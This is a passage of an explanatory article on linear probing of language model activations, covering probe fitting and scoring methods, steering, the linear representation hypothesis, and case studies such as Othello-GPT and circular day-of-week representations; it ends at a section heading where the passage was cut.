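# Linear probes for sentiment, space, time and political perspective in language models

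## How a linear probe is trained and scored

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained to predict a label from the internal activity of a neural network. For a language model, the label might be a city's latitude, a film review's tone or a senator's place on a liberal to conservative scale. The probe's input is a list of numbers that the language model computes while it processes the city's name, the review or a prompt about the senator. If the probe predicts well for items outside its training data, the label is linearly decodable from the model.

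Linear probes take little compute to train and work for any property that someone can label, so they have become one of the most common tools in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. A good score shows that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers tracks the label, but it does not by itself show that the model's later computation uses that sum, or that the label is the best description of what the sum measures.

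### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that passes up through the layers at each token the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information from the stream at one token to the stream at another, so the vector at a full stop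 can carry information about the whole sentence before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network of artificial neurons, works on each token's vector separately.

In the notation of Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, slightly rearranged, layer $\ell$ computes

$$m_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

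Here $r_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $x_{\ell,h}$ is the short vector that head $h$ produces, and the matrix $Q_{\ell,h}$ maps that vector to the width of the stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and each head's vector has 128. Any of these vectors is an activation and can be the input to a probe.

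There is no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to represent a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Training a probe therefore means fitting a weight for every coordinate, and together these weights define a direction in the space of activations.

### The procedure

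Probing starts with labelled inputs. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of 39,585 places and their latitudes and longitudes. They ran each name through Llama-2 models with frozen weights and saved, at every layer, the residual stream at the name's last token. This gives one table per layer, with a row for each of the $n$ places and a column for each of the $d$ dimensions of the residual stream. They then fitted a linear regression on some of the places to predict coordinates from rows, and measured how well it predicted the coordinates of the others.

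When the label is a fact about a named thing, the prompt can be just the name. Probing for political perspective takes a longer prompt. Kim and colleagues asked the model for a statement by each of 552 politicians associated with the 116th US Congress, using one prompt per politician. They started each reply with "In 2019" and the politician's name. The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head and fitted a separate probe to each head, which made 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat.

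*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe's performance as a function of the model, the model's training data, the probe and the labelled dataset. Changing any of these can change the score.

### Three ways to fit the direction

Every linear probe computes a score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a weight vector of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction, and the methods differ in how they set it.

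Ridge regression suits numerical labels such as latitude, a year or an ideology score. With the activations stacked in a matrix $A$ and the labels in $Y$, it finds

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the fit becomes unstable when activation coordinates are correlated.

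For labels that are categories the usual choice is logistic regression. It passes the score through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ to get a probability, and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely. With labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and the penalty included, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)\big)\Big] + \alpha\|w\|_2^2$$

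*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this form to the activation at a sentence's last token and tunes $\alpha$ on a separate development set. With more than two categories, the probe has one row of weights per category. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

The difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation at all. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

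$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Researchers use the difference between class means as a probe when they have two classes and care about the direction itself, for instance because they want to intervene along it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a reason to prefer it to logistic regression for this purpose. If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This helps classification, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. To classify new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark add a similar tilt on purpose, multiplying the difference in means $\theta$ by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The result coincides with linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the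 1930s.

In easy cases, the choice between the two kinds of probe hardly matters. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted both to positive and negative adjectives in the first layer of GPT2-small, a small, early language model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical and 0% means perpendicular.

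### A probe worked by hand

In this invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and six adjectives produce the values in the table. The positive words average (4, 2) and the negative words average (1, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 1). To turn this direction into a classifier, we place the boundary halfway between the averages, at (2.5, 1.5). The weighted sum $3x + y$ at that point is 3 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 9, so the score of an activation $(x, y)$ is $3x + y - 9$.

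| Word | Activation | Label | Difference of means: 3x + y − 9 | With covariance correction: 5x − y − 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (5, 2) | positive | +8 | +12 |
| lovely | (4, 3) | positive | +6 | +6 |
| good | (3, 1) | positive | +1 | +3 |
| dull | (2, 2) | negative | −1 | −3 |
| awful | (1, 0) | negative | −6 | −6 |
| dreadful | (0, 1) | negative | −8 | −12 |

A new word, "charming", has the activation (3, 2). Its score is 9 + 2 − 9 = +2, so the probe labels it positive.

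The last column shows the tilt. Within each class the two coordinates tend to rise together, with variances of 2/3 and a covariance of 1/3. Multiplying (3, 1) by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives (5, −1). Dividing a word's score by the length of the weight vector gives its distance from the boundary. For "good" and "dull", the two words nearest the boundary, that distance grows from 0.32 to 0.59, while the other four words move closer. "Charming" again scores +2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88. Logistic regression with no penalty would tilt the direction further. On data that a line can separate perfectly, its direction converges to the one that gives the widest gap between the classes, which here is (2, −1), 45 degrees from the difference of means.

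All three probes classify every word correctly, but two of them give the second coordinate a negative weight even though positive words have a higher average on it. Perfect classification therefore does not determine a probe's direction, and anyone who interprets a probe's weights as a description of the concept should say which method produced them.

### Reading the scores

For numerical labels, the standard measure is R², the share of the variation in the held-out labels that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values.

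Spearman correlation can stay high when R² falls. Kim and colleagues cubed the ideology scores, which keeps every lawmaker's rank but distorts the distances between them, and retrained their probes. The best rank correlations stayed close to 0.84, while R² dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.6. A high Spearman correlation therefore shows that the probe can order lawmakers from left to right, but not whether it gets the distances between them right.

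When a probe predicts categories, its accuracy is the share of held-out items it labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, and it can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 5% of emails are spam, a classifier that labels every email "not spam" is right 95% of the time. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) avoids this problem and doesn't depend on a classification threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

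### Choices that change the result

A probe's score depends a good deal on which layer it is trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² for places and dates rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues found that the attention heads that best predicted ideology were mostly in the middle layers. Nobody knows the best layer beforehand, so most researchers try many and keep the one with the highest score. That score is slightly optimistic unless fresh data confirm it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which probes for motives, addresses this by fixing its range of layers in a pilot run and registering the choice before the main data came in.

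Token position can matter as much. A transformer of this type processes text from left to right, so only the later tokens can hold information about a whole phrase. For news headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better date predictions from a full stop added after the headline than from the headline's last token. Marks and Tegmark also used the closing punctuation mark. When they used the final word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected which word it was, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Probes can also pool activations across tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum. Averaging does not always help. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the average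 over a task's tokens carried a visibly weaker preference signal in Gemma-3-27B than the tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the reply.

A probe can be trained on the residual stream or on the output of a single attention head. The residual stream holds everything that has accumulated up to a given layer, so it is the natural place to test whether information is present at all. A single head holds only what that head has moved, so a head probe gives some indication of where in the model the information is. It also has fewer weights to fit, 128 instead of 4,096 in Llama-2-7b-chat. However, there are a thousand head probes to choose among, and any of them may catch only part of the signal. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads, the rank correlation for that model rose from 0.854 to 0.870. This small gain suggests that the good heads carry much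 the same information.

A probe with more weights can overfit more easily. A linear probe on $d$ coordinates can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to $d + 1$ examples in general position. A residual-stream probe trained on a few hundred examples will therefore often classify its training data perfectly, but that score is worthless as evidence. The penalty reduces overfitting, and researchers set its strength by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, fit the probe on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Kim and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000 and chose 1. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, searched from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ and chose $10^{-4}$ for a logistic probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

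These numbers can't be compared across studies, partly because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Many researchers first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a list, is fairly typical of current practice. It standardises all 1,280 coordinates of the residual stream at one layer, then fits a penalised logistic regression on 1,000 prompts to predict which of 20 positions an item occupies, a task on which chance accuracy is 5%. It tests the probe on 1,000 new prompts and repeats the whole procedure eight times with fresh data.

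The split between training and test data is the easiest thing to get wrong. If songs by one artist fall on both sides, a probe for release dates can score well by recognising the artist. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by one creator on the same side, along with all New York locations in the same complex. The balance of classes also matters when examples are scarce. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, using 1,750 negatives instead of as many negatives as positives raised AUC by 0.045 on average among the five best probes. The advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

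### Asking, fine-tuning and steering

Asking the model where Vienna is would be simpler than training a probe, but the answer depends on everything that happens between the probed layer and the output, including whatever the model has learned about how to respond to questions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) takes both measurements in the same model. It injects one of nine sentences into the activations of OLMo 3, an open model. A nine-way logistic probe then predicts the sentence from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and separately the model answers with a digit from 1 to 9. If the probe is right and the answer is wrong, the information was in the residual stream but did not reach the output. The reverse can also happen, since a model may work out an answer in later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses.

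Training a probe changes only the probe and leaves the model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning instead continues training the model itself on the labelled examples, so good performance afterwards shows what the model can learn from them.

Steering uses the same direction for another purpose. Kim and colleagues took the weights $\hat\theta_{\ell,h}$ of their ideology probes and replaced each chosen head's activation during text generation with

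$$x_{\ell,h} + \alpha\,\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}\,\hat\theta_{\ell,h}$$

where $\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. Probing reads a score off the activation, whereas steering alters the activation and watches the text. What a successful push proves is a separate question from how well the probe predicts.

### From word vectors to language models

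The idea that directions carry meaning became well known through static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) describe how to solve analogies by arithmetic on these vectors. For example, the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) adds a geographic example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris".

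The famous analogy examples make the method look more reliable than it was. In one comparison by Mikolov and colleagues, their skip-gram model found the exact word for 55% of the semantic questions, and the search excluded the words in the question, which removed some likely wrong answers. The regularity was still real, and it is closely related to probing. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if a model stores a sentence as a sum of terms, each binding a word to a role such as subject or object, then both analogies and linear probes follow mathematically. Probes they built from this formula largely matched the accuracy of trained probes on number sequences and simple three-part sentences.

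Researchers began to train classifiers on word vectors soon after the analogies appeared. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, and to 2016 work on finding grammatical properties inside a translation system. The name "probe" and the clearest early statement of the method come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many points without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed.

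They also probed a small digit-recognition network before training it. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random transformations can make data easier to separate, so a good probe score does not always reflect something the network learned. Later researchers designed control tasks to address related concerns.

For several years, researchers mostly probed language models for grammatical features such as parts of speech, tense and sentence structure. From 2023 they turned to more abstract targets. Tigges and colleagues studied sentiment, Gurnee and Tegmark studied places and dates, and Marks and Tegmark studied truth. Kim and colleagues followed with political perspective in 2025. The fitting methods barely changed, but the labels became harder to defend. Annotators mostly agree on what a noun is, but an ideology score is itself estimated by a statistical model of how politicians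 vote, so a probe trained on those scores has the same omissions as that model.

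## What it means for a concept to be linearly represented

After a probe succeeds, researchers often write that the model represents the concept linearly. This can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence. For the tone of a film review, the weakest claim is that it can be linearly decoded from the model's activations. A second claim is that tone has one direction, and the projection of an activation on that direction gives how positive the review is. A third, much broader claim is that every concept in the model has a direction of this kind. The fourth is that the model computes with the direction, so changing the projection would change what the model writes.

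In practice, one of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. Linear probes can read the days of the week from the activations of several models, but no single direction represents the days. GPT-2's activations have the days neatly arranged, yet the model fails at simple arithmetic with them.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

All four claims are called the "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted the papers that use the phrase and found 5 by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The earliest, from 1976, is a psychology paper about how people picture numbers along a line. The recent growth followed a 2022 paper on toy models, in which Elhage and others hypothesized, roughly, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

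That wording leaves open whether it means all features or some. Lewis Smith pointed this out in a 2024 essay and separated two versions. In the strong version, a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. In the weak version, a network represents some features as directions. This is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of those features. It also gives little support to anyone studying a new concept, since finding a direction for sentiment doesn't show that ideology has one. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version, and that many of them use it mainly to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors.

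Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the strong version into two claims. The first is that each representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that the whole activation is a sum of such representations, with only a few of the many possible ones active at any moment. Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim. Zhang and McCoy show that the second needs refinement too. If a network stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of a vector for each number, it would store 2, 7, 1 as the same sum and could never learn to reverse a sequence. Networks do learn this, so their activations must also encode each number's position.

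The causal version concerns what changes in the model when one concept changes and everything else stays the same. It uses pairs of outcomes that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

### Subspace, measurement and intervention

The main source for the causal version is Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that researchers were using "linear" in three senses without saying how these were related. Park and colleagues illustrate each with an example:

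- Subspace: the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", as in the word-vector analogies.
- Measurement: a linear probe can tell whether a text is in English or French.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the model's activation for "He is the" makes "queen" more likely as the next word and "king" less likely.

At the output of the model, some algebra connects the three. Let $h(x)$ be the last-layer activation for a text $x$, and let $u_y$ be the vector that the model's final matrix assigns to the token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{h(x)\cdot u_y}$, so

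$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\left(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}\right)$$

The difference between the two word vectors is therefore also the weight vector of a linear probe for the model's log-odds of "queen" over "king". If we add a vector $v$ to the activation, these log-odds change by exactly $v\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$. The concept here is a property of the next word, whereas most probing studies look for a property of the text the model has already read.

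The cosine similarity between a steering vector and a probe's weight vector can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first coordinate of every word vector. The dot products between them stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. A steering vector of (1, 1), which we add to activations, becomes (2, 1). A probe's weight vector of (1, 1), which we multiply with activations, becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.8.

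Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from this kind of transformation that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and linearity alone doesn't provide one. So a probe's weights aren't necessarily the right vector to steer with, even if the probe succeeds.

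The solution that Park and colleagues propose is to choose the inner product on semantic grounds. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the construction compactly. One applies an invertible matrix $A$ to the word vectors, after subtracting a constant, and the inverse transpose of $A$ to the activations. The predictions do not change, but both kinds of vector now share one space, in which the same vector can serve for measuring and for steering. Steering should also be selective: if $v$ is the vector for gender and $z$ is a separable concept such as language, then

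$$P(z\mid h+\alpha v)=P(z\mid h)$$

for any strength $\alpha$.

In Llama-2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation between languages, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for that between parts and wholes. The evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular is weaker than it looks. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including where the theory does not predict it. High dimension alone explains much of this. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so we would expect a value close to zero even without the theory.

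Perfect selectivity also becomes impossible once a model has more concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a plane. Spaced as widely as possible, their three lines are 60 degrees apart, so moving 1 unit along any of them changes the projection on each of the other two by 0.5.

The approach through pairs also leaves out concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal", which has no counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such concepts, but it still applies only to the last layer, because the algebra depends on the step that turns activations into word probabilities.

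### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. A claim is testable only if it specifies a model $M$, a location $\ell$ in that model, a feature $f$, a dataset or distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, and whether it concerns representation formation or representation use.

For formation, let $h_M^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ at location $\ell$, let $y_f(x)$ be the correct value of the feature, and let $L_f$ be a measure of error. In slightly changed notation, their definition says that $M$ represents $f$ linearly at $\ell$ over $\mathcal{D}$ if and only if

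$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L_f\left(W h_M^{(\ell)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

A concept is linearly represented if a single linear readout predicts it with an average error no greater than a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$ over inputs of a given kind. For a probe that sorts inputs into categories, the average error can be one minus its accuracy.

Use is a further condition that applies only where formation holds. We specify an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$ that changes the feature's value in the activation $h$. The model uses the representation over $\mathcal{D}$ if replacing $h$ with $\mathcal{I}_f(h)$ changes the output as a real change in the feature would. No probe score can establish use, because probing tests only formation, the path from input to activation, and use depends on the path from activation to output.

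In their work on places, Gurnee and Tegmark specified the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset, but they did not set a tolerance beforehand. Under the definition, researchers choose the tolerance themselves, so a probe with an R² of 0.9 could pass or fail depending on how strict they are. The definition also doesn't require the structure to come from training, so in principle a network with random weights could satisfy it for an easy feature.

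A claim that a concept is linearly represented needs to name the dataset, because results can differ widely between datasets. Lee and colleagues recall that the same GloVe vectors, a set of static word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on the usual analogy questions but less than 30% on a larger and more varied set. The claim also needs to name the feature, because one word can cover different things, and a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for another. In Park and colleagues' work, "gender" is the step from "king" to "queen", while in Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, it is bias in sentences about nurses.

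Some theory suggests that findings about one model's last layer could carry over to similar models. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Separately trained models never agree that exactly, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a version for approximate agreement. If two models' outputs are close, their last-layer activations are close to linear transformations of each other, with an error that depends on the final matrix. Neither result covers the middle layers, where most probing takes place.

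### The usual argument

Researchers usually argue that a model represents a concept linearly by showing that a linear probe predicts the concept's label on held-out items and that a nonlinear probe, which could have picked up more complicated patterns, does no better. They have made this argument for places and political ideology, where nonlinear probes improved on linear ones very little.

A probe can score well on held-out items without detecting the intended concept, because those items usually come from the same collection as the training items and share its accidental correlations. For example, if most of the positive film reviews in a dataset are about comedies, a probe for sentiment can score well by detecting comedy, and it will do equally well on held-out reviews from the same dataset.

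How a linear probe compares with a nonlinear one depends on the kind of nonlinear probe and how much data it was trained on. A flexible probe trained on a few hundred examples may do no better than a linear one only because it overfits, and a different kind of nonlinear probe can do better. Lee and Kondor treat linear probes as the first member of a family of polynomials. The next member can also multiply pairs of coordinates. On a task that depends on agreement between two tokens, adding one product of two linear readouts raised AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over the linear probe in Pythia models of several sizes. Whether a linear probe is enough therefore needs checking for each concept.

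The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If both premises hold, the label can be decoded linearly from the activations, and the more flexible probes that the researchers tried found nothing further. This doesn't establish that the concept has a single direction, as the days of the week show, or that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The reverse inference is also unsafe. A nonlinear probe can clearly beat a linear one even when the representation is linear, and in the best-known case, the conclusion that the representation was nonlinear turned out to be wrong.

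### Othello and the choice of label

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture each other's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, and the researchers wanted to know whether it represented the state of the board internally.

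Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each tile on the board was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of tiles at every layer, only a little better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, each a small network with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

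| Probe and labels | Best accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The change of labels matters so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whose disc it is, and no weighted sum of the two can separate black from white. Let $t = +1$ when black is to move and $t = -1$ when white is, and let $o = +1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $o = -1$ for one that is "yours". A disc is black exactly when $t$ and $o$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $t \times o$. A weighted sum $at + bo + c$ that separated the colours would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the disc is black, and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where it is white. Adding the first two conditions gives $2c > 0$ and adding the other two gives $2c < 0$, which is a contradiction.

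The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. On average, about half the tiles are empty, and the model represents emptiness linearly. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be correct on about 75% of tiles.

So the nonlinear probe's success shows that the probe could combine ownership with whose turn it was. The model didn't need this combination, since the rules of Othello are the same for both players and legal moves depend only on who owns what. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and they give an example from physics. The gravitational force between two bodies depends on the square of their distance. If a network that computes this force contains a neuron equal to the squared distance, we could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance,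 which suits the task better.

The relabelling made the Othello results fit the linear hypothesis, but if researchers may redefine the feature every time a linear probe fails, the hypothesis can never be falsified. The Othello case is convincing because of a separate test. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. A more complicated method based on nonlinear probes did about as well, with an average of 0.12.

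Even here, the model used its representation of the board only partly. From about the middle of the game, its predictions of legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler calculations take over as the board fills up.

The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

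### Days of the week on a circle

In the Othello case, changing the labels to "mine" and "yours" lets a single direction separate the two. The days of the week raise a different problem, because any ordinary numbering along a line distorts some of the distances between them. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, they are six units apart on the line but only one day apart in the week.

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, place the days around a circle in calendar order. They describe the circle with two numbers for each day $\alpha$:

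$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Suppose a model's activations contained only these two coordinates, and we fit a linear regression to predict the day's number from them. The best fit is $4 + \cos - 2.08\sin$, and the last column of the table gives its predictions.

| Day | Number | Cosine | Sine | Best single linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.00 |
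| Tuesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.75 |
| Wednesday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 2.20 |
| Thursday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.00 |
| Friday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.80 |
| Saturday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 6.25 |
| Sunday | 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

The score orders the days reasonably well in the middle of the week but fails around the weekend, placing Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Its R² is 0.66. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model has a rough, noisy representation of the days, but in this example the representation is perfect.

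Two linear readouts, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the day's angle, are enough to recover the day. A reading of (−0.90, 0.43) corresponds to an angle of 154 degrees. Each day takes up 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so this is day 3, Wednesday. Neighbouring days are all the same distance apart, including Sunday and Monday, and adding two days means turning by 103 degrees. Starting from Saturday, at 309 degrees, this gives 411 degrees, which is equivalent to 51 degrees, or Monday. Converting the two coordinates to an angle is a nonlinear step, however.

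A seven-way linear classifier would also classify these activations perfectly. It can use each day's cosine and sine as the weights for that day, so that the correct day scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62 and the rest score less. A nonlinear probe could not improve on that, so both premises of the usual argument would hold even though the days had no single direction. Real activations have thousands of other coordinates, so a regression may be able to fit the numbers 1 to 7 as well, and a good fit would not rule out a circle.

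Whether the circle counts as "linear" depends partly on the definition. Engels and colleagues say it is linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, here a plane, and nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They also ask whether a two-dimensional feature is just two separate features. Latitude and longitude might be such a pair, since one can vary more or less independently of the other. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because if the cosine is 1, the sine has to be 0. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

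The circle of weekdays also shows the difference between forming a representation and using it. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 answered only 8, about what guessing would give, although it has the circle too. In Llama and Mistral, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, at least in the early layers. This is good evidence that the two models use the circle. But in 2026 Feucht and colleagues argued that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition, which would mean that a model can arrange days on a circle without using it to calculate.

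Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had observed that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" shift the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the circle were a continuous clock. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that explicit clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they moved the activation up to halfway along the circle towards the next day, the hour that the model predicted for a train or a meeting changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

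They also moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. The days therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a ring than points on a continuous circle. When researchers fit a smooth line or curve through a limited set of examples of any concept, the points between those examples may likewise have no meaning of their own.

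Lee and colleagues list other shapes that are not single directions, which show that the strong version of the hypothesis is false. Llama 3 8B and two other models place numbers on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers, and Llama 3 70B does something similar with the periodic table. In a GRU, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, tokens' positions form concentric layers like an onion, so the length of a vector carries the information rather than its direction.

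*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests a weaker claim, the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept lies in some linear subspace. The circle of days satisfies this. As evidence, the paper reports that removing such subspaces erased most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural, and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. The hypothesis is informative only if the subspace is small, since the full activation space is a linear subspace of itself and contains all the information.

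### Why linear structure arises at all

Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so it is surprising that linear probes work so often. The three main explanations are based on the training objective, the training data and the architecture.

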